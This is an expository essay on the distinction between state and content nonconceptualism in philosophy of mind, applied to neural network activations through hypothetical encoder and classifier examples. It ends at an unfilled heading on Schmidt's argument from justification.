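# State and Content Nonconceptualism Applied to Neural Network Activations

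## Contents, concepts and activations: the background

In the philosophy of mind, a mental state is usually said to have nonconceptual content if it represents the world as being a certain way and its bearer can be in it without having the concepts needed to describe what it represents. Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and most of the literature since has been about human perception, such as that of a person who can see more shades of red than she has concepts for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) notes that philosophers have also applied it to the minds of animals and infants, and to "subpersonal" states, which belong to a mechanism inside a person, such as an early stage of visual processing, rather than to the whole person.

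Activations, the lists of numbers that the layers of an artificial neural network compute for a given input, resemble subpersonal states in some respects, which raises the question of whether they too are nonconceptual. The question has two versions, because "nonconceptual" may describe either what a system needs in order to be in a state or what kind of content the state has. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck drew this distinction in 2000. Both versions use the same terms.

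### Content, vehicle and format

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses a street map of Toronto as an everyday example of representation. The map's content is that the streets are laid out in a certain way. The map is correct if the streets cross where its lines cross and incorrect otherwise, and these are the content's correctness conditions. The inked paper is the vehicle, the physical item that carries the content. A photocopy is a new vehicle with the same content, whereas moving one line on the map by a centimetre changes the content but barely alters the vehicle.

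Format is how a system of vehicles is organised to carry content. On a map, distances on paper stand for distances on the ground, so drawing two streets also means showing how far apart they are. A written list of junctions has the format of sentences and can leave the distances out. The map and the list may still give the same information about which streets cross, so a difference in format does not settle whether there is a difference in content.

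Writing on neural networks often fails to distinguish vehicle from content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, traces the confusion to the word "feature". In a well-known 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues described features as things inside a network that are connected by weights, and elsewhere as things in the picture, such as dog heads. For an image classifier, the post proposes counting dog heads, curves and fur among the contents, and looking for the vehicles among the activations of units and the directions in activation space.

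### Three standards for having a concept

Concepts matter to this debate because of a constraint on how to describe what people believe. Someone who believes that her car is in the driveway does not thereby believe anything about elementary particles, even though a physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of them. A description of her belief has to respect how she thinks of that state of affairs, so it should use only concepts that she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the conceptual constraint. Nonconceptualists hold that it does not apply to some states. Which states these are depends on what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers apply very different standards for that.

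By the most lenient standard, discrimination, a creature has the concept of an F if it can tell Fs from non-Fs, or act suitably towards them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any evidence that an animal represents Fs would then also be evidence that it has the concept, which leaves hardly any room for nonconceptual representation. The standard also admits too much. Brandom (2008) points out in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science* that a chunk of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Humans, too, can sort things without conceptual thought. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing /r/ does not require a representation of /r/ that the hearer could use in deliberate thinking.

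A more demanding standard is free recombination, which Evans stated as the generality constraint. It requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the door is red and that the kettle is hot must also be able to think that the kettle is red. A young infant's expectations about objects that pass behind a screen arguably fail this test, because the capacities that produce them work only within that one domain.

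How hard the constraint is to meet depends on how one reads it. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, find that Evans's wording leaves open what kind of ability the constraint demands, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many of the possible recombinations a thinker must manage. Evans himself excluded combinations that mix categories, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that human thought perhaps only approximates the ideal. Ordinary people probably fail the constraint if all three matters are read strictly, but it becomes nearly trivial if all three are read loosely. A report that some network "satisfies the generality constraint" is therefore of little use unless its author specifies the reading.

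John McDowell sets the strictest standard for having a concept. The thinker must be able to justify certain judgements that involve the concept, and for him justifying a judgement means stating reasons for it in language. A milder version requires only that the judgements be justified, whether or not the thinker could defend them. Another allows that a creature might identify its reasons without communicating them to anyone.

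Brandom's example of a parrot shows how far apart the lenient and strict standards are. A trainer has taught the bird to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The parrot passes the test of discrimination because it separates red things from the rest, and we can suppose it never makes a mistake. But it draws no conclusions from what it squawks, such as that the thing is coloured or that it cannot be green all over. It does not treat the thing's being red as a reason for anything, and it can give no reason for its verdict. More training in telling reds apart would not change this. Brandom makes the same point with a person holding a wand that lights up at "grivey" things. She can label every object in the room correctly and still have no idea what she has found out about them.

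Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, rejects both sorting and inference as accounts of concept possession. He holds that to have the concept of a C is to be able to think about Cs as such, a criterion that gives experimenters little to work with. Brandom sees no point in arguing over the minimum standard for a concept. He allows anyone to call a mere label a concept, provided that they do not then credit the labeller with the understanding that comes with richer concepts. The same caution applies to artificial systems, because whether a language model has concepts depends largely on which of these standards is used.

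### How a network turns an image into vectors

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. A layer of 768 units turns its input into a vector, or list, of 768 numbers, which is the layer's activation for that input. A training algorithm sets the weights. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the algorithm uses a "loss function" to measure how badly the network has done on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

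A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into one or more vectors. Many encoders use the transformer, the architecture also used in language models, and begin by cutting the image into a grid of square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels can be cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 numbers, because each of its 256 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a patch vector, then adds a vector that marks the patch's position in the grid.

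The patch vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from the others, much as a language model updates the vectors for words and pieces of words. By the last layer, the vector that began as a patch of blue may also depend on the beach below it. The encoder then produces a single vector for the whole image, called the image's embedding, either by averaging the patch vectors or by using an additional vector that has passed through the layers with them.

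What an embedding registers depends on the training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known product of contrastive training on images and captions. Its designers coupled an image encoder with a text encoder that produces embeddings of the same length. The training algorithm takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity s(i, j) of every image i to every caption j. It converts these into probabilities, so that the probability of caption j given image i is

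exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most similar caption. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true caption, averaged over the images, together with the corresponding average for finding the image that belongs to a caption. As the loss falls, the embeddings of true pairs move together and those of the N² − N false pairs move apart.

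The encoder learns from captions rather than from a list of categories, and people who write captions rarely mention that one red is slightly more orange than another. So the training offers little direct reward for preserving such a difference, although the difference may well survive in the embedding as a by-product of weights that serve other purposes.

Researchers use probes to find out what has survived. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. For an activation vector a, a linear probe computes w·a + b and classifies the input as F if the result is above zero. The researcher fits w and b on labelled inputs and then tests the probe on new ones. High accuracy on the new inputs shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the network uses it. Nor does it show that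 the network has the concept of an F, because the researcher supplied that concept when she chose the labels.

### When an activation represents something

In machine learning, almost any intermediate stage between input and output counts as a "representation". Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this usage reduces the representational theory of mind to the claim that some things are causally relevant to processing. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner list the requirements: an activation must carry information about something, later processing must use that information, and the activation must be capable of being wrong.

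Information is the easiest of these to satisfy. Yetman measures it as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Here H(X) is the entropy of X, or how widely the probabilities spread over its possible values, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once one knows Y. Mutual information is above zero whenever X and Y are not independent. By that measure, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would conclude that the map represents the ink.

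The condition of use excludes the ink, since nothing a traveller does with the map depends on that information. Researchers test for use in networks by intervening on an activation and observing what changes. Millière and Buckner report that when experimenters erased the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. They also describe Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from transcripts of moves alone. Experimenters altered its activations to "flip" one square of the board, and its next move changed to suit the altered position. Such evidence is much stronger than a successful probe, because it connects the putative content with what the system does.

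Neither condition explains how a state could be mistaken. Suppose that flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog and that bees occasionally do. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Most naturalistic theories explain error by appeal to function. On these theories, the state is supposed to respond to flies because it was selected for doing so. Training can play the role of selection for a network. If a network's state has such a function, researchers can also test for misrepresentation. When a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activation at that moment, shift the activation towards "singular", and see whether the model then produces a singular verb.

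Yetman argues that language models have representations on the basis of four conditions. These spell out information and use in more detail, but none of them concerns error. The conditions may be enough for his purpose of showing that the models do more than look up memorised answers. They are not enough for a debate about content, because content consists in correctness conditions, and a state that cannot be incorrect has no meaningful correctness conditions.

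Several philosophers doubt that networks, or subpersonal mechanisms generally, have contents or concepts. McDowell and John Searle regard talk of content below the level of the person as "as if" talk, a view that fits poorly with the practice of cognitive scientists. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben 2023) surveys doubts about networks in particular. Kieval argues against representational accounts of them altogether, and Boge holds that networks develop only proxies, which play the inferential role of a concept in some contexts but do not capture its meaning. Freiesleben himself allows that networks may learn human concepts. He denies only that single units represent them, since the units in question often respond only weakly to instances of the concept, and this leaves open whether whole vectors do.

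### Two reds

The standard example in the literature on perception involves two colour chips, red27 and red29. A person who is not a colour expert can see that they differ, but her only concept for either is *red*, and she judges both to be red.

In a hypothetical network version, an encoder receives two patches, A and B, of slightly different red, and gives them different vectors. A classifier takes these vectors as input and has one label for each basic colour, so its only label for either patch is "red". Suppose the vectors have just two numbers each, (0.90, 0.20) for A and (0.90, 0.26) for B, and the classifier answers "red" whenever the first number exceeds 0.5. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and real classifiers weigh all of them. The system sorts red from non-red, as the parrot does, and has no more reasons for doing so than the parrot has.

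So far, the case supports only the claim about information, not the further claim that the encoder represents two shades where the classifier has one concept. The second number differs between A and B, but the classifier ignores it, and if nothing else reads the encoder's vectors, nothing uses the difference. Suppose we add a matching component that receives a vector and picks from a tray of samples the one with the nearest vector. This component treats A and B differently because of the second number, and a researcher who changed that number from 0.20 to 0.26 would see it pick a different sample.

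It is harder to establish that the vector can misrepresent. Suppose the encoder gives patch A in dim light the same vector it gives patch B in daylight, and the matching component picks B's sample. We could say that the vector misrepresents A's shade. We could also say, as with the frog, that it correctly represents a disjunction, B-in-daylight-or-A-in-dim-light. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know what training selected the vector's second number for. If the encoder learned only from captions that read "red", training may not have selected that number for anything.

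## The two claims and how they differ

Gareth Evans held in 1982 that the senses supply nonconceptual information, which a person turns into conceptual thought when she judges that things are a certain way. He was less definite about what makes the information nonconceptual. Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, finds four ideas about this in Evans's book. First, people share perception with animals, which Evans thinks do not have beliefs in the full sense. Second, perception resists correction by belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Third, what a person hears depends partly on what she is disposed to do. Evans thinks it makes no sense that two people could hear a sound as coming from the same direction and yet be disposed to react to it in quite different ways. Fourth, he doubts that anyone has as many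 general colour concepts as shades she can tell apart.

Only some of these ideas concern missing concepts. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can describe the illusion using just the concepts of a line and of length, which they already have. The point about shades does concern missing concepts, and it became central to the later debate. Philosophers drew two different conclusions from it, often without noticing the difference.

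### The conceptual constraint

Under the conceptual constraint, a description of someone's belief may use only concepts she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the constraint's appeal to the assumptions that a description should be as faithful as possible to how the person apprehends the world, and that how she apprehends it depends on the concepts she has.

Giving up the demand for faithfulness removes the constraint for all states, including beliefs. Philosophers who identify what someone believes with a function from possible worlds to truth values appear to give up this demand, since few believers know anything about possible worlds. Evans's successors keep the demand but deny, for some states only, that apprehending the world in a certain way depends on having the matching concepts. On their view, "red27" may correctly specify how a colour chip looks to a person who has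 only the concept *red*, because the chip looks that shade to her.

### Conditions on a state and kinds of content

In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000), Heck separated two claims that this case might support. The first, which Heck called the state view, is that being in a certain perceptual state does not require having the concept *red27*. The second, the content view, is that what the state represents differs in kind from what a colour expert believes when she believes that the chip is red27. If the description of the case is right, the first claim is true, but it is a further question whether the second is.

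The state view needs a definition of which states require concepts. Let K(s) be the set of concepts needed to specify the content of a state s. A type of state whose states have content is concept-dependent if a thinking and perceiving subject must have every concept in K(s) to be in any state s of that type. It is concept-independent if such a subject can be in a state s of that type while lacking one or more of the concepts in K(s).

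The definition concerns what is possible, so it does not matter that many perceivers happen to have the concepts. A paint manufacturer who has the concept *red27* may be in a concept-independent state when she looks at the chip, if she could have been in that state without the concept. A state is not shown to depend on a concept by the number of perceivers who have both, since a single perceiver in the state without the concept would show that it is independent. The definition also applies only to states with content. Rusting iron needs no concepts, but it is a nonconceptual representation of damp air only if it represents damp air. An activation must likewise represent something before it can count as a nonconceptual state.

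In the phrase "needed to specify", only a specification that reveals how the state presents the world counts towards K(s). Crane makes this point in *The nonconceptual content of experience* while discussing a definition by the philosopher Adrian Cussins, who calls such a specification canonical. Suppose that thinking about Vienna is identical with some brain property B. A person can have B without any concept of B, since thinking doesn't require knowing neuroscience. It does not follow that she can think about Vienna without a concept of Vienna, because "B" does not reveal how her thought presents the world. Similarly, an encoder can produce the vector (0.90, 0.20) without having the concept of a vector, but "(0.90, 0.20)" describes the vehicle, so the encoder's lack of that concept is irrelevant to whether the state is concept-dependent.

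Crane defines a state as having nonconceptual content if a subject can be in it without having the concepts that canonically characterise the content. He applies this definition to a tree whose 70 rings carry the information that it is 70 years old, since the tree does not need the concept of a year. Although Crane presents this as a definition of a kind of content, it concerns what a subject must have to be in the state, so it belongs to what Heck calls the state view.

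The term "state view" is also used in two ways. Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007) describes the state view as "wholly neutral" on what the contents of perception are, so someone who holds it in this sense can accept or reject the content view. According to Schmidt's *Nonconceptual Content*, a chapter of the book *Modest Nonconceptualism*, other authors use the label for the combined claim that perceptual states do not require the concepts and that their content is nevertheless conceptual, like that of beliefs. Schmidt's examples of this use include José Luis Bermúdez, Josefa Toribio and Heck's own 2000 paper.

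An objection to the combination does not necessarily apply to the neutral claim. Bermúdez, for instance, asks how content made up of concepts could capture the way things look to a perceiver who has none of those concepts. This is a good question for anyone who thinks perception has conceptual content, but the neutral claim does not imply that it does. It is therefore better to reserve "state nonconceptualism" for the neutral claim and name the combination in full.

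Which claim is true also matters to the theory of knowledge. If perception and belief have the same kind of content, a person who sees that a cup is yellow can believe the same content she perceives, and her perception is then a straightforward reason for the belief. State nonconceptualists can accept this account, but content nonconceptualists have to explain how a perception can be a reason for a belief with a different kind of content. Heck thinks they can explain this, and McDowell disagrees.

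### The terms of Speaks and Crowther

Other philosophers have drawn much the same distinction in different words. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, says that a state has relatively nonconceptual content if its content includes contents that its bearer does not grasp at the time. It has absolutely nonconceptual content if its content is a different kind of content from that of beliefs and thoughts. Crowther (2006), in *Two conceptions of conceptualism and nonconceptualism*, distinguishes claims about the constituents of perceptual contents from claims about the subject. In his terms, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, content is compositionally nonconceptual if it does not consist of concepts, and possessionally nonconceptual if a subject can be in the state without possessing the concepts that characterise it.

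"Relative" and "possessional" correspond to the state view, and "absolute" and "compositional" to the content view, but the terms are not exact synonyms. Speaks's relative notion concerns what a subject grasps at a given time. Suppose a painter acquires the concept *red27* on Tuesday. Her experience of the chip on Monday has relatively nonconceptual content, but the same kind of experience on Wednesday does not, although the type of state may have been concept-independent all along. Similarly, if engineers attached a component to a network that gave the system a concept of shade A, the encoder's vector for A would stop being relatively nonconceptual even though its values had not changed.

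The terms for the content view differ too. Whether a content is compositionally nonconceptual depends only on that content, while whether it is absolutely nonconceptual depends on how it compares with the content of beliefs. If neither beliefs nor perceptions have contents that consist of concepts, both kinds of content are compositionally nonconceptual, but neither is absolutely nonconceptual.

Speaks shows how easily an argument can conflate relatively and absolutely nonconceptual content. Christopher Peacocke argued in 2001 that some human perception has nonconceptual content because animals, which may have no concepts, share some of its contents. If "nonconceptual" means "relatively nonconceptual", then animals without concepts do have perceptions with nonconceptual content, but it doesn't follow that humans do, since humans may grasp the contents that animals cannot. If it means "absolutely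 nonconceptual", then any such content that animals share with humans would be nonconceptual for humans too, but the animals' lack of concepts doesn't show that their perceptions have such content.

### Having a concept and exercising it

All these definitions of the state view are based on which concepts a subject has. Schmidt (2015), in *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough*, argues that they should be based on which concepts the subject exercises. Anyone who wants a German bank account must have an address, but we learn nothing from this requirement about the nature of bank accounts or their contents. Similarly, having a concept might be merely a background condition for being in a mental state. On Schmidt's proposal, a state is nonconceptual if a subject can be in it without exercising all the concepts needed to specify its content.

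Schmidt supports the proposal with a theory of experience that resembles Michael Tye's. On this theory, the contents of experience are nonconceptual, but an experience must also be ready to affect the subject's beliefs, and she needs concepts that match the experience to form those beliefs. If the state view is about possession, such experiences are concept-dependent, because nobody could have them without the concepts. If it is about exercise, they are nonconceptual, because the subject uses the concepts only when she forms a belief. Schmidt claims only that the theory is coherent, not that it is true or exactly Tye's. Its coherence is enough to show that the possession and exercise readings can classify the same state differently.

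The drawback of the proposal is that it is hard to detect whether people are exercising a concept. McDowell says that a perceiver "draws on" concepts in experience rather than exercising them, and it is not obvious what observation would distinguish the two. The exercise of concepts is easier to test for in networks. In the hypothetical system with two reds, the encoder passes its vectors to a classifier that has the single label "red". If a researcher removes the classifier, the encoder still gives patch A the vector (0.90, 0.20). So even if the classifier had the concept *red*, the system would not be exercising that concept in producing the vector. The case would be less clear if the network fed the classifier's output back into earlier layers, because removing the classifier could then change the vector.

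### How a theory of content can settle the matter

Whether the content view is true also depends on what contents are, and some theories of content imply an answer without any study of perception. For example, a woman might look at a chip c, see it as red27 and believe that it is red.

On the possible-worlds theory, the content of a state is the set of possible worlds that fit it. Her belief has the content {w : c is red in w}, the set of worlds in which the chip is red. Her perception has the content {w : c is red27 in w}. Every world in the perception's set is also in the belief's set, because whatever is red27 is red. The perception therefore excludes more possibilities, but its content is of the same kind. Robert Stalnaker holds that all content should be understood this way. As Heck points out, the theory suits certain logical relations well, since the content of a conjunction is the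 intersection of two sets. But it gives logically equivalent beliefs the same content, even though they may affect behaviour differently. Stalnaker (1990) accepts that such contents are coarse-grained and argues that they are enough to explain the relations between language and thought.

Russellian theories take contents to consist of objects and properties. The belief has the content ⟨c, being red⟩ and the perception has ⟨c, being red27⟩. The constituents of these contents are the chip and its colour, not anyone's concepts of them. Again, belief and perception have the same kind of content.

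On a Fregean theory, named after Gottlob Frege, the constituents are senses, which are ways of thinking of objects and properties. de Sá Pereira (2015), in *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism*, uses Tybalt in *Romeo and Juliet* to show why senses are needed. Tybalt believes that Romeo loves Juliet but not that the son of Montague does, because he does not know that they are the same man. If the content of each belief were just that man and the property of loving Juliet, Tybalt would both believe and disbelieve the same thing. Senses remove the contradiction because Tybalt has two ways of thinking of the same man.

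In this debate, Fregeans usually identify concepts with senses, so the woman's belief consists of a concept of the chip and the concept *red*. This leaves open how to specify her perception. McDowell holds that its content is also conceptual and includes a demonstrative concept, which she could express by saying that the chip is "coloured thus". Peacocke holds that perception has scenario content, which consists of ways of filling the space around the perceiver.

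So the content question is open for someone with a Fregean theory of belief. But someone who applies either the possible-worlds theory or the Russellian theory to every state must hold that perception and belief have the same kind of content, even if people see many shades they have no concepts of. That person can still ask whether perception requires concepts. Speaks concludes that the only plausible case for absolutely nonconceptual content would combine an argument that perception has Russellian content with a separate argument that thought has Fregean content. He adds that much of that work belongs to the philosophy of language.

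De Sá Pereira thinks there is no such thing as *the* content of an experience, and that the choice of theory depends on what one wants to explain. To explain how someone can see one object twice without realising it, for example in a mirror, he recommends contents made up of nonconceptual ways objects appear, in which case content nonconceptualism is true. To explain how two people attend to the same object from different positions, he recommends Russellian contents or sets of worlds, in which case only state nonconceptualism is true.

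Heck had already denied that the choice is a matter of convenience. One could measure temperature with ordinals instead of real numbers by matching each real number to an ordinal. But the relation among the ordinals that stood for "colder than" would be arbitrary, whereas the usual order of the real numbers mirrors the order of temperatures. Similarly, Heck holds that structured contents are appropriate for beliefs only if the structure corresponds to something in the believer. A thinker's ability to think that a is F must come from two separate abilities, one to think of a and one to think of a thing as F. These must explain why she meets the generality constraint, since meeting it is not enough by itself.

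For networks, this has a practical advantage over de Sá Pereira's pluralism, because experimenters can look for separate abilities. But it assumes that how a state is built bears on the kind of content it has, and critics of the inference from state to content nonconceptualism would want an argument for that.

### The four combinations

State and content nonconceptualism concern separate questions, so four combinations are possible. The columns below use Crowther's compositional notion. On Speaks's absolute notion, beliefs could never have nonconceptual content, because that notion defines nonconceptual content by contrast with the content of beliefs. The network examples are hypothetical and use free recombination as the standard for having a concept.

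| | Content consists of concepts | Content does not consist of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-dependent | Person: the belief that the kettle is red, on a Fregean theory. Network: a language model's record that the kettle is red, which the model can form only by combining reusable abilities for *kettle* and *red*, if its content is a Fregean thought. | Person: the same belief, on Stalnaker's theory. Network: the same record, if its content is the set of situations in which the kettle is red. |
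| Concept-independent | Person: seeing a chip as red27 without the concept *red27*, if the content is the Fregean thought that the chip is red27. Network: an embedding of a picture of a red kettle, from an encoder that cannot recombine *red* and *kettle*, if its content is the thought that the matching caption expresses. | Person: the same experience, if its content is a distribution of colours over the surfaces in view. Network: the same embedding, if its content is a distribution of colours over the picture. |

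Each row lists the same states in both columns. A philosopher can move a state to the other column just by changing her theory of content, but to move it to a different row she has to show something different about the abilities its bearer must have.

Beliefs, as Stalnaker understands them, are in the top right cell because a belief may require concepts even if its content contains none. Someone who thinks that all content is of one kind must distinguish belief from perception in some other way, and one candidate is that only belief requires concepts. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne (2021) makes this requirement almost a matter of definition. For him, to have the concept *dog* is to believe that … dog …, for some way of filling in the dots. So anyone who believes that the kettle is red has the concept *red*, whatever propositions are. Byrne also argues that all perception involves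 belief, even in lizards and bees. If he is right, perception belongs in the top row too.

One difficulty with this cell is that a set of worlds does not determine which concepts one needs to specify it. The worlds in which a flat tile has three straight sides are also those in which it has three corners, so the set alone does not determine whether a believer needs the concept *side* or *corner*. Stalnaker's beliefs count as concept-dependent only if something else, such as the sentence that reports the belief, determines the relevant concepts.

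The bottom left cell looks odd because it contains thoughts that the subject cannot think. Crane describes a case that would belong there if any constituent of a content counted as a concept. Computational theories of vision analyse some visual states into representations of "zero-crossings", which mark places where brightness changes most steeply. People see without having the concept of a zero-crossing, so on this thin notion of a concept, the visual system is in states whose contents consist of concepts that the person lacks. Crane takes this as a reason not to define concepts so thinly. On a more demanding notion the cell may be empty, and some philosophers argue that it must be, because lacking the concepts implies a different kind of content.

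### Placing the two reds

The woman who sees the difference between red27 and red29 but has only the concept *red* belongs in the bottom row, as long as she has no demonstrative concepts of the two shades. The description of her case doesn't determine which column she belongs in.

The encoder gives patch A the vector (0.90, 0.20) and patch B the vector (0.90, 0.26), but we first need to ask whether these vectors represent shades at all. Suppose they do, because training gave the second number the function of registering shade for the matching component. As described, the system picks samples for patches and does nothing else with shades, so by the standard of free recombination it has no concept of either shade. Its states therefore belong in the bottom row too.

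On Heck's account, the column depends on whether the system represents this patch as having this shade by combining two abilities, one for the patch and one for the shade, that it also uses separately. A researcher could test this by copying the second number from B's vector into the vector for another object, such as a red kettle. If the matching component then picked B's sample for the kettle, and similar swaps worked for many objects and shades, the shade would be a reusable part of what the vectors represent. If the encoder registered shade differently for every object, the swaps would fail, and there would be little reason to think the contents consist of concepts.

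The same experiment is also relevant to the choice of row. Successful swaps would be evidence that the system has a concept of B's shade after all, at least by the standard of free recombination. But a state is concept-dependent only if the system could not be in it without the concept, and successful swaps would not show that. To test for dependence, the researcher would have to disable the system's ability to recombine shades and check whether the vectors still represented them. A defender of the possible-worlds theory could choose the column without an experiment. She would put the vector in the right-hand column because she takes its content to be the set of situations in which the patch has that shade.

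Content nonconceptualism requires a contrast with the content of beliefs, so the encoder would not be a case of it even if it belonged in the right-hand column. Only the classifier's output "red" resembles a belief in this system, and the classifier sorts patches much as the parrot sorts red things, without drawing any conclusions. If that output also lacks conceptual content, the system provides no contrast between two kinds of content. Comparing the vector with human beliefs instead would show a difference between networks and people, not between two states of the network.

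## Whether lacking the concepts shows a different kind of content

Nonconceptualists have usually started from cases in which a perceiver lacks some concept and concluded that perception has a special kind of content. In 2005 and 2006, Alex Byrne, Jeff Speaks and Thomas Crowther objected that such cases establish at most state nonconceptualism, and that a conclusion about the kind of content requires a further premise. Their critics have proposed several such premises.

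### Arguments that stop at the state claim

In *Perception and conceptual content*, Byrne (2013) treats the content claim as the one really in dispute and argues that two prominent arguments for it fail, one from the richness of experience and the other from the continuity between human and animal perception. On richness, Speaks remarks that even if an experience contains more detail than a lifetime of thoughts could capture, this shows only that perception contains more information, not that the information is of a different kind.

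Michael Martin's (1992) argument from memory has the same limitation. In his example, Mary plays a game with an eight-sided die and a twelve-sided one. She treats all dice with more than six sides alike and has no concept of a dodecahedron. Later she acquires the concept, remembers the game and realises that one of the dice was a dodecahedron. Martin concludes that her original experience presented the die as a dodecahedron. Speaks disagrees, because people can infer more from a remembered experience than the experience contained. He remembers seeing the words *Ad majorem dei gloriam* on a plaque at school before he knew any Latin. He can now work out their meaning, but that meaning was not part of what he saw.

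Suppose Martin is right about the dice anyway. Mary's experience then represented a dodecahedron when she had no concept of one, which state nonconceptualism allows. Her later judgement might still have exactly the same content as that experience.

Another argument is that a child seems to acquire the concept *red* by seeing red things, which is hard to explain if she needs the concept to see them as red. Speaks replies that the experience could explain why she has the concept even if no one could have the experience without having the concept. But the learning argument, too, is about what a perceiver needs, so even if it succeeded, it would not settle what kind of content her experience has.

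Schmidt points out that the objection also affects conceptualists. If we can infer nothing about content from requirements on concepts, then proving that nobody can see red without the concept *red* would not prove that the content of seeing red consists of concepts.

### What explains the need for concepts

José Luis Bermúdez (2007) replied that the state claim is unmotivated without the content claim. On the state view, having a belief requires concepts, but having a perception does not. This difference needs an explanation, and the natural one is that beliefs and perceptions have different kinds of content. A philosopher who holds that they have the same kind of content needs a different explanation.

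Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021) answers in *Nonconceptualism and content independence* that content nonconceptualists face the same question. This seems right. The claim that a belief's content consists of concepts doesn't by itself explain why the believer must possess them. The explanation also requires that nobody can stand in the relevant relation to such a content without possessing the concepts in it. That is plausible for belief, but whether it also holds for perception is part of the dispute.

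Sanhueza Rodríguez also offers an explanation based on functional role, meaning what typically causes a state and what the state does. Following David Armstrong, he describes perceptions as ways the environment affects an organism. The environment can affect an organism's senses whatever concepts the organism has. Having a belief is not a matter of being affected in this way, so something other than the world must determine which belief a person has. He thinks the person's concepts determine this.

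The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards such an appeal to functional role as close to restating the problem, since one can ask why the role of belief depends on concepts when that of perception does not. But some differences in role explain differences in what is required. A photocopier and a translator can work from the same letter, but only the translator has to know its language. Bermúdez could answer that the photocopier does not represent what the letter says, whereas a perceiver does represent what she sees. The example therefore shows that a difference in requirements need not come from a difference in the thing processed, but it doesn't settle whether a subject can represent a content made up of concepts she lacks.

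Bermúdez makes a related point about how people acquire observational concepts such as *red*. One explanation is that they can discriminate red things from others. He holds that this ability depends on how things look to them, and so on the content of their perception, and he doubts that the state view can bring the explanation to an end. Sanhueza Rodríguez replies that how things look may itself depend on, or simply consist in, what a perceiver can discriminate.

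In the hypothetical network with two reds, the matching component treats the patches differently because their vectors differ. This difference between the vehicles is enough to explain the discrimination, so no one has to classify the vectors' content. But if the component picked the wrong sample and a researcher wanted to call that a misrepresentation, she would need to say what the vector represents. She could say that it represents B's shade without deciding whether that content consists of concepts.

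### How a creature apprehends the world

Josefa Toribio (2008) argued more directly that state nonconceptualism implies content nonconceptualism. She starts from the assumptions behind the conceptual constraint, which are that a specification of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, and that how it apprehends the world depends on its cognitive capacities. She concludes that nobody can properly ascribe conceptual content to the states of a creature without conceptual capacities. If a creature can perceive something without the relevant concepts, the content of its perception is not conceptual.

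The argument works only if contents are fine-grained enough to reflect ways of apprehending things. If contents are sets of possible worlds, a creature without concepts may have a state with the same content as someone's belief. Toribio rejects such contents because they fail to distinguish states that affect behaviour differently. As de Sá Pereira explains her argument, a subject may perceive a as F but not perceive b as F, even though a and b are the same thing. Neither sets of worlds nor Russellian contents distinguish perceiving a as F from perceiving b as F.

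Laura Duhau (2011) accepts that there is a difference but places it in the representation instead of the content. Following Fodor, she holds that a mind can represent one object with two mental representations that differ in form, just as the same number can be written "12" or "XII". A person can then believe that a is F and disbelieve that b is F, where a and b are the same object, without having two contents for it. Toribio explains such cases with two contents, while Duhau explains them with two representations, which this report calls vehicles. If she is right, a creature's capacities may affect how it represents something without affecting the kind of content it represents.

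De Sá Pereira objects that people are not conscious of the form of a mental representation. When someone fails to realise that she is seeing one object twice, the explanation must mention how the object appears to her, which he thinks is part of the content. Schmidt puts the objection as a dilemma. If a difference in vehicle makes no difference to conscious experience, it cannot affect what the experience justifies. If it does change the experience, the content of the experience already reflects it.

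These objections are serious for a theory of conscious perception but much weaker for activations, because researchers who explain an encoder's behaviour are not trying to capture how an object consciously appears to it. If the encoder maps two photographs of one kettle to different vectors, and a later component responds differently to each, the difference between the vectors may fully explain the difference in response. Toribio's argument therefore needs a further reason to count every behaviourally important difference in a network as a difference in content.

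One theory of concepts would strengthen her conclusion. In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, Toribio considers the view that having a concept is having an ability, which a thinker exercises whenever she entertains a content containing that concept. On this view, it would be incoherent to say that someone perceives a content made up of concepts she lacks, since she would be exercising abilities she does not have. Heck's account is of this type. On Fodor's account, having a concept is instead having a particular mental representation, and the incoherence does not arise in the same way.

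### Schmidt's argument from justification

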